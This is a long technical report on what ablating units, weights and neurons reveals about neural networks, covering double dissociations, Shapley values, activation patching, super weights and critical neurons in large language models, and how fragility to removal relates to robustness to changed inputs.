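The best-known apparent counterexample comes from *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), in which Plaut trained a network to map written words to their meanings, represented as sets of semantic features. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more features than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections, which feed activity back to settle on a meaning. Abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent ones impaired concrete words more.

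Bullinaria replied that this is consistent with his own findings. Both sets of connections contribute to both kinds of word, but to different degrees, so one should expect opposite deficits. He argued that the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two locations modules. If he is right, even a strong double dissociation shows only a difference of degree. Plaut damaged whole sets of connections, so his result applies to single hidden units only by analogy.

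Bullinaria also found an exception to his own rule. In networks with 100 hidden units, he varied how often the irregular items appeared in training. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular items, removing a few units hurt the regular items more, while removing many hurt the irregular items more. By choosing the amount and type of damage, he could obtain a strong double dissociation without any modules. The dissociation came from a balance between frequency and regularity in the training data. He gives the same explanation for a network that Marchman trained on English past tenses in 1993, in which irregular verbs resisted damage better than regular ones. Marchman had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones.

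The training data can determine which group of inputs a damaged network fails on. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, repeated an earlier study of a network that names animals and man-made objects. In one replication, cutting connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more, as in the original study. When they trained the network on an older set of items, cutting connections impaired the naming of man-made objects more. They traced the difference to statistics of the training items, such as each category's average number of features. An explanation of why a network fails on A and not on B may therefore have to start with how A and B differ in the training set.

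*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* warns against relying on selected extreme results. It describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations were just the tails of a bell curve of performance. A researcher who damages a network in many ways and looks for the most lopsided results will always find some. Removing unit 12 causes the same losses every time, so they aren't a sampling fluke. But removing it did more damage than removing any of the other nineteen units, and the most extreme unit is a poor guide to how the whole network divides its work.

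Failing to find a double dissociation also proves little. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network that does have two modules of 100 units each, plus 200 other units. Removing 40 of the 400 units at random would nearly always damage both modules, and by my calculation would leave a given module untouched only about once in 200,000 attempts.

### Transistors and video games

Inferring what a part does from what fails without it is easiest to check in a machine that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the console could still draw the first frame of each game.

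Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Disabling any one of another 200 stopped two games, and disabling any one of a further 186 stopped only one. Disabling almost any other transistor made no difference. The reasoning that leads someone to call a hidden unit a "4 detector" would also lead them to call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" and others "Space Invaders transistors".

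Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and none is specific to a game. A game still starts without a part it does not need for starting, so the lesions show which parts each game happens to use. They doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

The experimenters sorted the damage by game because they had three games to test, but a processor is made of parts such as registers and adders, none of which corresponds to a game. Digit labels may match a network's internal divisions just as poorly. Removing unit 12 affected four digits severely and two others moderately, as one would expect if the unit's role did not follow the division into ten classes.

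Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled the code the processor was running, for example by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. The equivalent for a network is to test it on inputs that differ in only one respect. The analogy is limited because engineers designed the processor, and a trained network may have more redundancy. The lesions also differed from zero ablation, because Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on.

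### Why removing one element at a time gives biased results

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed every part of a small network that plays Space Invaders, first one at a time and then in many combinations. An evolutionary algorithm, not gradient descent, had produced the network. It had 51 connections and 19 units: 12 inputs, six outputs (one for each possible action) and a single hidden unit. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a human player.

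Removing unit 0 and all 11 of its connections barely changed the score. But cutting just one of those connections, the one from unit 0 back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. How important unit 0 appears therefore depends on whether one removes whole units or cuts single connections.

Unit 0 is the output for "do nothing". Input unit −4 strongly excites it, and the inhibitory loop suppresses it. Without the loop, unit 0 becomes overactive, so the network keeps choosing to do nothing and loses. If unit 0 or its connection from unit −4 is also removed, the loop is no longer needed and the network plays normally. When a second lesion repairs the harm done by the first, neuroscientists call it a *paradoxical lesion effect*, and they have observed it in cats and humans.

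| Connection from unit −4 to unit 0 | Inhibitory loop on unit 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Normal |
| Present | Cut | Freezes |
| Cut | Present | Normal |
| Cut | Cut | Normal |

To take account of combinations, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised for dividing a payoff fairly among the members of a team. Imagine adding the $n$ elements of the network back one at a time, in some order $R$. Let $S_i(R)$ be the set of elements already present when element $i$ arrives, and $v(S)$ the score of the network with only the elements in $S$. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average change in score on its arrival, over all possible orders:

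$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big].$$

A simplified calculation uses only the two connections in the table and counts normal play as 1 and freezing as 0. The loop adds nothing if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its value averages ½. The connection from unit −4 subtracts 1 if it is added first and changes nothing if it is added second, so its value averages −½. Removing one connection at a time gives the loop an importance of 1 and the other connection an importance of 0, which fails to identify the connection that creates the need for the loop. This calculation is the present author's, but the signs agree with what Fakhar and Hilgetag found in the full network using 1,000 sampled orders. The loop had a high positive value, the connection from unit −4 had a negative one, and unit 0 ranked as the most important unit.

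They also found that a second check can add false confidence when it only appears independent of the first. The elements whose individual removal hurt the score most also tended to change the correlations between the units' activities the most. Both measures came from removing one element at a time, so both missed the same interactions between elements.

One weakness of Shapley values is that they depend heavily on badly damaged networks, which may behave nothing like the intact one, because on average half of the other elements are missing when an element is added. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that a Shapley value measures how much an element contributes, not what it computes. They used the values to pick out a few units, then found the inhibitory loop by looking at those units' activity.

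### When an important unit looks dispensable

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a unit does nothing because removing it does no harm. If two units back each other up, removing either one alone does no harm, so both look useless, although each would have a Shapley value of ½.

Removing a unit can also break one group of inputs and spare another because only the spared group has a backup, even if the unit normally plays the same role for both. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, illustrates this with writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. A right-handed person normally stands up and uses the right hand for both. If the right hand is injured, the person can still pick fruit with the left hand but can no longer write. If the legs are injured, the person can still write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. This is a perfect double dissociation, even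 though both tasks normally use the hand and the legs. It arises only because each task has a substitute for a different body part.

In these examples, the backup was already there or the person chose a new strategy. A network can also compensate automatically, without retraining, because later units recompute their activations from whatever reaches them. Khemais describes the *Hydra effect*, in which ablating an attention layer in a language model causes later layers to change their behaviour and make up for some of the loss. The measured damage then understates what the layer was doing. He also cites experiments on nine models in which an ablation activated dormant backup components and distorted estimates of importance.

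An earlier example, in which a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u)$ from an early unit's activation $u = 3$, can also show how this *self-repair* works. The later unit now has an outgoing weight that favours the right answer, and the score is

$$s = u + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-u) - 1.$$

In the intact network, the later unit is silent and the score is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. The early unit's direct contribution is 3, more than the whole margin, so its contribution ratio of 1.5 predicts that the answer will flip. But when a researcher deletes it, $u$ becomes 0, the later unit's activation rises to 1, and the score is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2. Nothing has changed. (This version is also the present author's own.)

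Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a damaged network of close to the minimum size could create, destroy or even reverse a dissociation. In networks with units to spare, retraining always made up for the damage completely.

### Patching measures a difference, ablation a level

*Activation patching* is the main alternative to ablation. A researcher records a unit's activation on one input, the donor, then runs the network on another input, the receiver, with the unit held at the recorded value. If the answer changes to the donor's, the unit seems to carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

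Researchers often treat patching and ablation as two ways of measuring the same importance. Khemais proves that they measure different quantities, in an idealised model where components add their contributions independently to a single score. In the notation used here for a unit that feeds the score directly, with donor $x_A$ and receiver $x_B$, the score on the receiver changes by

$$\text{patching: } a_j\big(h_j(x_A) - h_j(x_B)\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -a_j h_j(x_B).$$

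The effect of patching a unit depends on the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while the effect of ablating it depends on its absolute level on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other. Khemais constructs cases with two or more components in which patching any one component flips the receiver's answer but ablating any one leaves it unchanged.

A version of his construction with ReLU units shows how patching can make a unit look decisive while ablation makes it look unnecessary. Two units each have an activation of 1.5 on $x_A$, an activation of 0 on $x_B$, and an outgoing weight of 1. The output bias is −1, so the score is 2 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$. Patching either unit's activation from $x_A$ into $x_B$ raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Deleting either unit lowers the score on $x_A$ to 0.5, which is still correct, and changes nothing on $x_B$.

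The constant unit from the beginning of this section has the opposite profile. The table compares both with a single detector that has no backup. This detector has an activation of 1 on $x_A$ and 0 on $x_B$, and is paired with a bias of −0.5.

| Unit | Activation on $x_A$ and $x_B$ | Patched from $x_A$ into $x_B$ | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant unit | 1 and 1 | No change | $x_A$ fails |
| One of two backup units | 1.5 and 0 | $x_B$ flips | Both stay correct |
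| Single detector | 1 and 0 | $x_B$ flips | $x_A$ fails |

A researcher needs both ablation and patching to find out whether a unit carries the relevant information and has no replacement. Ablation cannot distinguish the detector from the constant unit, which carries no information about the input. Patching can, but it cannot distinguish the detector from a unit with a backup.

Khemais saw part of this pattern in one of his trained transformers. Patching a single site pushed the score past the donor's, yet ablating the weights at that site left the network correct on most inputs of the receiver's kind. As with ablation, finding the effect of patching an early unit requires rerunning the network. Patching alone can also mislead. Khemais cites work in which it changed a model's behaviour through a direction in its activations that the model does not normally use.

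### Which claims a single removal supports

With unit 12 held at zero and its other weights unchanged, this network misclassifies most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. If the test images are a fair sample, it will do the same on new images of the same kind.

A selective failure is also enough to refute some theories. Anyone who proposes that the network recognises 4s without using unit 12 has to explain why it fails on them when that unit is removed. Chater similarly argues that even one deficit after a brain injury can be strong evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single removals more to test hypotheses about how a system works than to map functions onto its parts.

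Claims about what the unit does need further evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond the ablation |
|---|---|
| The network depends on changes in the unit's activation, beyond its usual level | Correct answers still fail when the unit is at its average or at any other constant |
| The unit carries information that separates A from B | Its activations differ between the groups, and patching it between matched inputs moves the answer |
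| The unit responds to a particular feature | Its activation follows the feature on new inputs where the feature and the class label come apart |
| The computation for A depends on few units besides this one | A small set that includes the unit can do the task with all the others frozen, and joint removals reveal no backups |
| Training on this task tends to produce such a unit | Similar units appear in repeated runs from different random starts |

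Both XOR units pass the test with constants, and the constant unit fails it at once.

The guess that unit 12 detects a long downstroke is easy to test. A researcher could draw 7s with very short stems, and 5s with a long straight line down one side, and record the unit's activation on both. If the activation is high on the altered 5s and low on the altered 7s, the unit responds to the stroke rather than the digit. If the activation barely differs between any of the images, the unit is probably acting as a bias, and the researcher would have to look in the other nineteen units for what distinguishes a 4 from a 3.

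## Critical units in larger networks

Extra width usually protects a network by spreading the work over more units, but removing one or a few units still breaks some large networks. In a *selective loss*, the network gets one group of inputs wrong and still handles the rest, as the small digit network did without unit 12. In a *general collapse*, it gets almost everything wrong. Most recent reports about very large language models describe general collapse. They show that large networks can be fragile, but they are much weaker evidence that large networks also fail selectively.

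### Two units that track singular and plural

The best-documented selective loss in a network of moderate size comes from *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019). The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network in which each unit has a memory that the network can write to, keep or clear at every word. It had 1,300 hidden units in two layers of 650, and had learned to predict the next word in Wikipedia text with no special training in grammar.

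Lakretz and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "the boys near the car", and checked whether it rated "greet" as more likely than "greets". They built the sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then set each hidden unit to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Only removing unit 776 or unit 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to around chance (50%).

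| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | Little change |
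| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | Little change | 82% |
| The boys greet | 100% | Little change | Little change |

("Little change" means a loss of less than 10%.) Removing unit 776 seriously hurt performance only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when the subject was singular. Removing either unit did not seriously hurt performance on short sentences.

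Neither unit is critical in the strict sense, because about half of the correct answers stay correct even in the worst rows. But the model chooses between only two answers, so it would be right about half the time even with no information about the subject. An accuracy of 48% may therefore reflect a complete loss of that information. On one template, with a name in the gap ("the boys near Pat greet"), accuracy fell from 68.9% to 39.9%, which is below chance, so the damaged model tended to favour the wrong verb there.

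The memory $C_t$ of an LSTM unit at word $t$ follows the rule

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t,$$

where $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information on offer. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. When the subject arrives, the number unit for that kind of subject opens its input gate and stores a value. Through the words that follow, $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ is small, so "car" does not overwrite "boys". Another unit, number 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its unusually strong connections to both number units push their gates toward these settings.

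The model also has at least ten short-range units that carry the number of the most recent noun. These are enough for "the boys greet", but they switch to singular when a singular noun such as "car" comes between the subject and the verb. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten. The network therefore has a backup for number only over short distances, which explains why losing one unit affects only some of the sentences with plural subjects.

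Here the deficit matches what the units encode. Lakretz and colleagues could read the subject's number from each unit's memory throughout the gap, and the outgoing weights had opposite effects on singular and plural verbs. They also replicated the key findings in models trained from different random starts. Whether the damage is one-sided may still depend on the replacement value. Unit 988 stores little when the subject is plural, so holding it at zero barely affects those sentences. Holding it at its average could move some of the errors to plural subjects, as happened in the XOR network.

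A selective loss may not show up on an ordinary test set. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy on a collection of natural sentences from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The loss from removing unit 988 showed up only on the constructed sentences.

### Selective losses in larger language models

For models with billions of parameters, the evidence of selective loss mostly concerns groups of units. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues on *language-specific neurons*, which support a model's abilities in particular languages. ("Neuron" is the usual word for a unit in these papers.) It also cites work in which disrupting many neurons of one type selectively impaired syntax. In a third study it mentions, masking neurons that each take part in a very large number of functions had only a modest effect.

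Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow a cleaner separation because different parts handle images and text. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, masked units in two such models. When they damaged the visual parts, the models still wrote fluent text, but it no longer matched the image. In InstructBLIP, this took masking 30 to 150 of the 9,216 units in the component that connects vision to language, depending on the object shown. In LLaVA, it took masking 61% to 97% of the 4,096 units in the corresponding component. The models selectively lost a whole ability, but none of these losses came from removing a single unit.

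### One weight that breaks a language model

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight from a large language model could increase its perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 13 equally likely tokens. Apple's *The “Super Weight”*, a post about the paper, shows Llama-7B producing gibberish after losing one such weight.

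A *super weight* is a connection in the down-projection, the last step of an MLP block. The down-projection turns the activations of the hidden units into numbers that the block adds to the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each position in the list is a channel. A super weight connects one hidden unit to one channel, so removing that unit would delete the super weight along with the unit's other outgoing weights.

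Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published, and all five models collapsed.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
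| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

ARC-Easy is a set of science questions with four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy because the test only requires the right option to score better than the other three. The damage can make all four options very improbable and still leave the right one with the best score.

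In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights they could find in the down-projections, with no measurable effect. The experiment shows that a large weight need not be important. The largest weights in one of the five models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B. The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal, because they chose the weights by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that produce spikes in the activations. The same Qwen model does collapse when Qin and colleagues mask a set of 11 neurons.

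Even a collapse this severe may be easy to repair. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting one weight in OLMo-1B and training a very small patch to a single row of the weight matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without restoring the original weight, through a new arrangement spread over many connections. The ability therefore didn't require that one weight, although the intact model relied heavily on it.

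### Very large activations

Language models contain *massive activations*, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every input. Yu and colleagues traced them to super weights. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and found that the same nine weights were among those producing the largest spikes for every passage. Later layers were trained with these values present, so deleting the source changes the input to all of those layers on every text.

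*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models of about the same size, LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In LLaDA-8B, channel 3848 is much larger than any other through the early and middle layers, and removing it made the model repeat tokens endlessly, whatever the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, no channel dominates, and removing the largest one reduced accuracy only slightly on a small set of maths problems.

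The paper suggests that the LLaDA channel works like a constant bias. If so, it is a large-scale version of the constant unit described earlier, and holding it at its average should do far less damage than setting it to zero. Citing the work on super weights, the paper says that the outliers in ordinary language models instead suppress very common words such as "the", which would otherwise displace the right ones.

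The rescaling step in these models suggests another way in which one large value could matter. Before each block, the model divides the channels by their root mean square. Suppose there are 1,000 channels, one with the value 1,000 and the others with the value 1. The root mean square is about 32, so each ordinary channel enters the next block as roughly 0.03. Without the large channel, the root mean square is about 1, and every ordinary channel enters the block 32 times larger than before. (The example is the present author's own.)

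Reversing the sign of the large value would leave this scale unchanged. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by different factors and measured perplexity, which was 5.54 in the intact model.

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Reversing the neurons' sign did far less harm than setting them to zero, which is expected if their size matters more than their sign. But rescaling doesn't fully explain the harm. In the example with 1,000 channels, a factor of 0.3 would enlarge the other channels only about threefold, and it is not obvious why that would be disastrous.

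Qin and colleagues argue that their neurons are not simply the ones with unusually large activations. As evidence, they report that the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision, but this only rules out rounding errors, since a large activation is large at any precision. Their stronger evidence is that masking up to 1,000 of the neurons with the largest activations did much less damage than masking their own few. They also report that the rescaling values did not change at all after masking. That would be surprising in a model whose predictions have collapsed, and they may have compared fixed parameters instead of the size of the signal. The link between these neurons and massive activations is plausible but unproven.

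### Sets of units that protect one another

Qin and colleagues searched 21 language models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, for critical neurons. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set neurons to zero one after another, starting at the top of the list, until perplexity on a short text rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 neurons. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing these neurons reduced scores on seven varied benchmarks to zero, and two of the models answered simple questions with strings of backslashes.

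For two of the smaller models, they also tested every combination of the four neurons they had found. The table gives the worst result for each number of neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Worst one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Worst two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Worst three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

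None of the four is a critical unit, because any one of them is enough to prevent the collapse. The final perplexities are also higher than even guessing would produce. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000, so these damaged models must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

Qin and colleagues propose that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on input from the others, and that the remaining neurons can partly compensate when one is missing. The table supports the second claim much better than the first. If each neuron needed the others to work, losing one should have disabled them all.

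It is less clear whether the other 19 models follow this pattern, because the search only added neurons to the masked set and never removed any. When a model collapsed at the third neuron, masking that neuron alone might have been enough. For example, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one neuron masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Masking only the third neuron would show whether it is critical by itself or only in combination with others. Likewise, a set of 45 may include many neurons that make no difference.

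### Four or five units in a vision-language model

Lu and colleagues found a similar collapse when they damaged the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Masking four units in the down-projections was enough to cause it, as was masking five in the *gate projections*, which control how active each hidden unit is. The same units caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object tested, from dogs to pencil boxes, and the collapse also occurred with text alone. Two of the four down-projection units were in layer 1 and two were in layer 30, with layers numbered from 0 to 31.

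Holding a gate at zero silences one hidden unit, because the gate multiplies that unit's signal. Masking a unit at the output of the down-projection removes the joint contribution of 11,008 hidden units to one channel, because that output is the sum the whole block adds to the channel. Masking "four neurons" can therefore be a much broader intervention than removing four hidden units, although masking five gates was also enough.

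Masking the first few gates made the descriptions match the images less and less well and introduced stray tokens, but perplexity stayed about the same. Also masking the fifth gate raised perplexity by a factor of more than 2,000.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the down-projection is a bottleneck, because it compresses 11,008 numbers into 4,096, and that losing critical units in it stops features from returning to the residual stream. The bottleneck can't fully explain the effect, because masking any four output units would narrow it by the same amount, yet masking randomly chosen ones had a negligible effect. These particular channels must differ from the others in some way, and the difference may be their very large activations. For LLaVA, Lu and colleagues ranked the units by activation size alone.

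InstructBLIP's language part has layers of the same size, but it collapsed only after the researchers removed at least 1,000 units, or more than 10,000 for images of trains. It may be more robust, but the researchers also ranked its units differently, multiplying each activation by the slope of the loss. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by slopes missed the critical neurons in their own models, so a better search might find a much smaller set in InstructBLIP too.

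### One neuron among a thousand, with feedback

A *reservoir network* is a recurrent network with many randomly connected units. In the standard version, training adjusts only the weights that lead to the output. Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge trained reservoirs of 1,000 neurons to reproduce a jagged wave (*Extreme sensitivity of reservoir computing to small network disruptions*, conference abstract, 2015). After they removed one neuron, the network could no longer reproduce the wave. On a second task, producing a peak at a set time, performance became random after they removed about 1.5% of the neurons.

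The abstract mentions no search for an especially important neuron. The cause seems to be the dynamics of the whole network. These reservoirs can operate in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow, and removing one neuron greatly disturbed the weight matrix's spectrum, which governs how activity grows or fades from step to step.

A simple model shows how feedback amplifies the loss. Let $d_t$ be the error in the network's state at step $t$, $\varepsilon$ the new error that the missing neuron causes at every step, and $g$ the factor by which the network multiplies any error already present:

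$$d_{t+1} = g\,d_t + \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $g$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.01. If $g$ is 1.1, it passes 1 after 49 steps. Making the network ten times as wide might reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, but the error would still pass 1 after 73 steps. These figures are this report's own calculations. In a real network, the activation functions eventually stop the growth. When errors grow, extra width therefore only delays the failure, and it may make growth more likely. *Reservoir computing using self-sustained oscillations in a locally connected neural network* notes that large random networks with strong recurrent weights become chaotic, which makes learning fail.

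Recurrence alone doesn't have this effect. The LSTM that tracks singular and plural is also recurrent, and it handled most sentences normally after losing any one unit.

Language models also have a feedback loop, because they read each word they write before choosing the next. Lu and colleagues think errors build up this way once enough units are missing. This could make the output worse, but a collapse can happen without it. Qin and colleagues measured perplexity on existing text, where the model reads the correct words regardless of its own predictions, and perplexity still rose by several orders of magnitude.

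### Size and the number of units removed

| Network | Size | What was removed | What failed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Lakretz and colleagues) | 1,300 hidden units | 1 unit | Agreement with distant subjects, either plural or singular | Set to zero |
| Reservoir (Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues) | 1,000 neurons | 1 neuron | The one signal it had learned | Deleted |
| Mistral-7B (Subramanian and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | 1 weight | Text in general | Set to zero |
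| LLaDA-8B (*Layer Collapse*) | 8 billion parameters | 1 channel | Every prompt | Pruned |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Qin and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 4 neurons | Text in general | Set to zero |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Qin and colleagues) | 72 billion parameters | 3 neurons | Text in general | Set to zero |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (Lu and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | 4 or 5 units | Text and images | Masked |

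Across these cases, a larger network does not need more damage before it fails. Even within the Qwen2.5 family, Qin and colleagues masked 3 neurons in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 45 in the one with 32 billion and 3 in the one with 72 billion. The way a network's work is distributed across its units seems to matter more than the number of units.

Researchers may have found no selective failures in the largest models partly because of how they looked. Lakretz and colleagues removed the units in their network one at a time and tested each removal on many kinds of sentence. Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by their response to noise and stopped when perplexity on one 30-token passage had risen tenfold. This method would probably have missed a unit that mattered only for, say, plural subjects in long sentences. Testing every unit separately would avoid this problem, but the largest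 model Qin and colleagues studied has over 1.1 billion neurons, so testing them on even one short text would take more than a billion runs.

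## Whether fragility to removal implies fragility to changed inputs

"Brittle" can describe a network's response to at least seven kinds of disturbance, and ablation directly imitates only one of them, the loss of a unit. A network that misreads nearly every 4 after losing one unit may therefore still read smudged or unfamiliar 4s correctly when the unit is in place.

| Disturbance | What changes | Example |
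|---|---|---|
| Unit loss | One unit's activation, on every input | A researcher holds unit 12 at zero |
| Weight noise | Many weights, usually by a little | Analogue components drift |
| Reduced precision | All the weights, by rounding | An engineer stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 32 |
| Hardware fault | One or more stored values, sometimes by a lot | A memory cell sticks at zero |
| Input noise | The input, at random | A grainy scan |
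| Distribution shift | The kind of input | Handwriting from another country |
| Adversarial input | The input, in whichever way does most harm | An attacker shifts each pixel slightly |

Input noise, distribution shift and adversarial changes leave every unit and weight in place. Even disturbances inside the network can differ in their effects. Suppose a unit's contribution is twice the margin. Removing the unit flips the answer, but shrinking its outgoing weight by less than half does not. A unit can therefore be critical even when a good deal of weight noise would leave the answer unchanged.

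*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tests noise and removal separately, in networks that learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The researchers multiplied every weight attached to a group of neurons by a random factor $e^s$, with $s$ drawn from a bell curve. The loss stayed stable even when $s$ had a standard deviation of 0.225, which typically makes a weight about 25% larger or 20% smaller. They also removed neurons from each group at random. In two groups of four neurons, removing all four had little effect on accuracy.

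### One function, several arrangements of units

Splitting both units of the XOR network into copies, as described earlier, leaves the network without a critical unit. It also leaves the output exactly the same on every input, including inputs that are noisy, unusual or adversarial. If $f$ is the original network and $g$ the split one, then

$$f(x + \delta) = g(x + \delta)$$

for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$. Any change to the input that fools one network fools the other. An attacker who can see the weights gains nothing either, because the usual attacks follow the slope of the loss with respect to the input, and the two networks have the same slopes.

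Removal fragility therefore depends on how a network implements its function, while input robustness depends only on the function itself. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a robustness measure that treats the network as a black box, so it must give both versions of the XOR network the same value.

One can also make a network more fragile without changing its function. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, copy each unit and then unbalance the outgoing weights. If the original weight is $\theta$, the copies get

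$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + b) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b),$$

where $b$ is a large constant. With $\theta = 1$ and $b = 21$, the weights are 11 and −10. They add up to 1, so the output is unchanged, but losing either copy now shifts the score by at least ten times the unit's original contribution. Every unit has an exact duplicate, and the network is more fragile than before.

The independence also runs the other way. Take a network with one hidden unit, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, that should answer "no" to the input 0 and "yes" to the input 1. It works with a threshold of 0.5 and also with a threshold of 0.9. In both cases, removing the unit breaks the answer to 1 and spares the answer to 0, so the vulnerable sets are identical. But the input 1 can fall by almost 0.5 before the first network gets it wrong, and by only 0.1 before the second does. (This example is the present author's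 own.)

### How far an input must move to silence a unit

A changed input can imitate removal if it drives the unit's activation to zero. For a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer, the shortest such change is easy to find. Let the unit have incoming weights $w_j$ and a positive activation $h_j(x)$. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the weighted sum by $w_j \cdot \delta$, and this can lower the sum by at most $\|w_j\|\,\|\delta\|$, where the bars denote length. Silencing the unit therefore requires

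$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{h_j(x)}{\|w_j\|}.$$

The minimum is enough when the change points directly against the weights.

In the XOR network, unit 2 has an activation of 1 on (1,1) and incoming weights of 1 and 1, whose length is √2. The silencing distance is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the nearest point at which the unit is silent is (0.5, 0.5). But the network's answer already changes at (0.75, 0.75), only 0.35 away, where the output reaches the threshold of 0.5 and unit 2 is still half active. An adversary has no need to silence the critical unit. (These distances are the present author's calculation.)

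If only unit 2 responded to the change, the answer would flip at a distance of about 0.18, a quarter of the silencing distance, because unit 2's contribution ratio is 4. The actual distance is twice that because the same change also lowers the activation of unit 1, which favours the wrong answer. Ablating a unit leaves the rest of the layer unchanged, whereas changing the input almost always changes other units too. For this reason, the output is 1 at (0.5, 0.5), but deleting unit 2 at (1,1) gives an output of 2.

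A changed input can also cause an error by switching a unit on, which zero ablation cannot do. At (0,1), unit 2 is inactive, so removing it has no effect. But if both inputs rise by just over 0.25, unit 2 is active and pulls the output below the threshold. Without unit 2, no increase in the inputs could make this answer wrong, so removing a unit that is critical for (1,1) makes (0,1) more robust to this kind of change.

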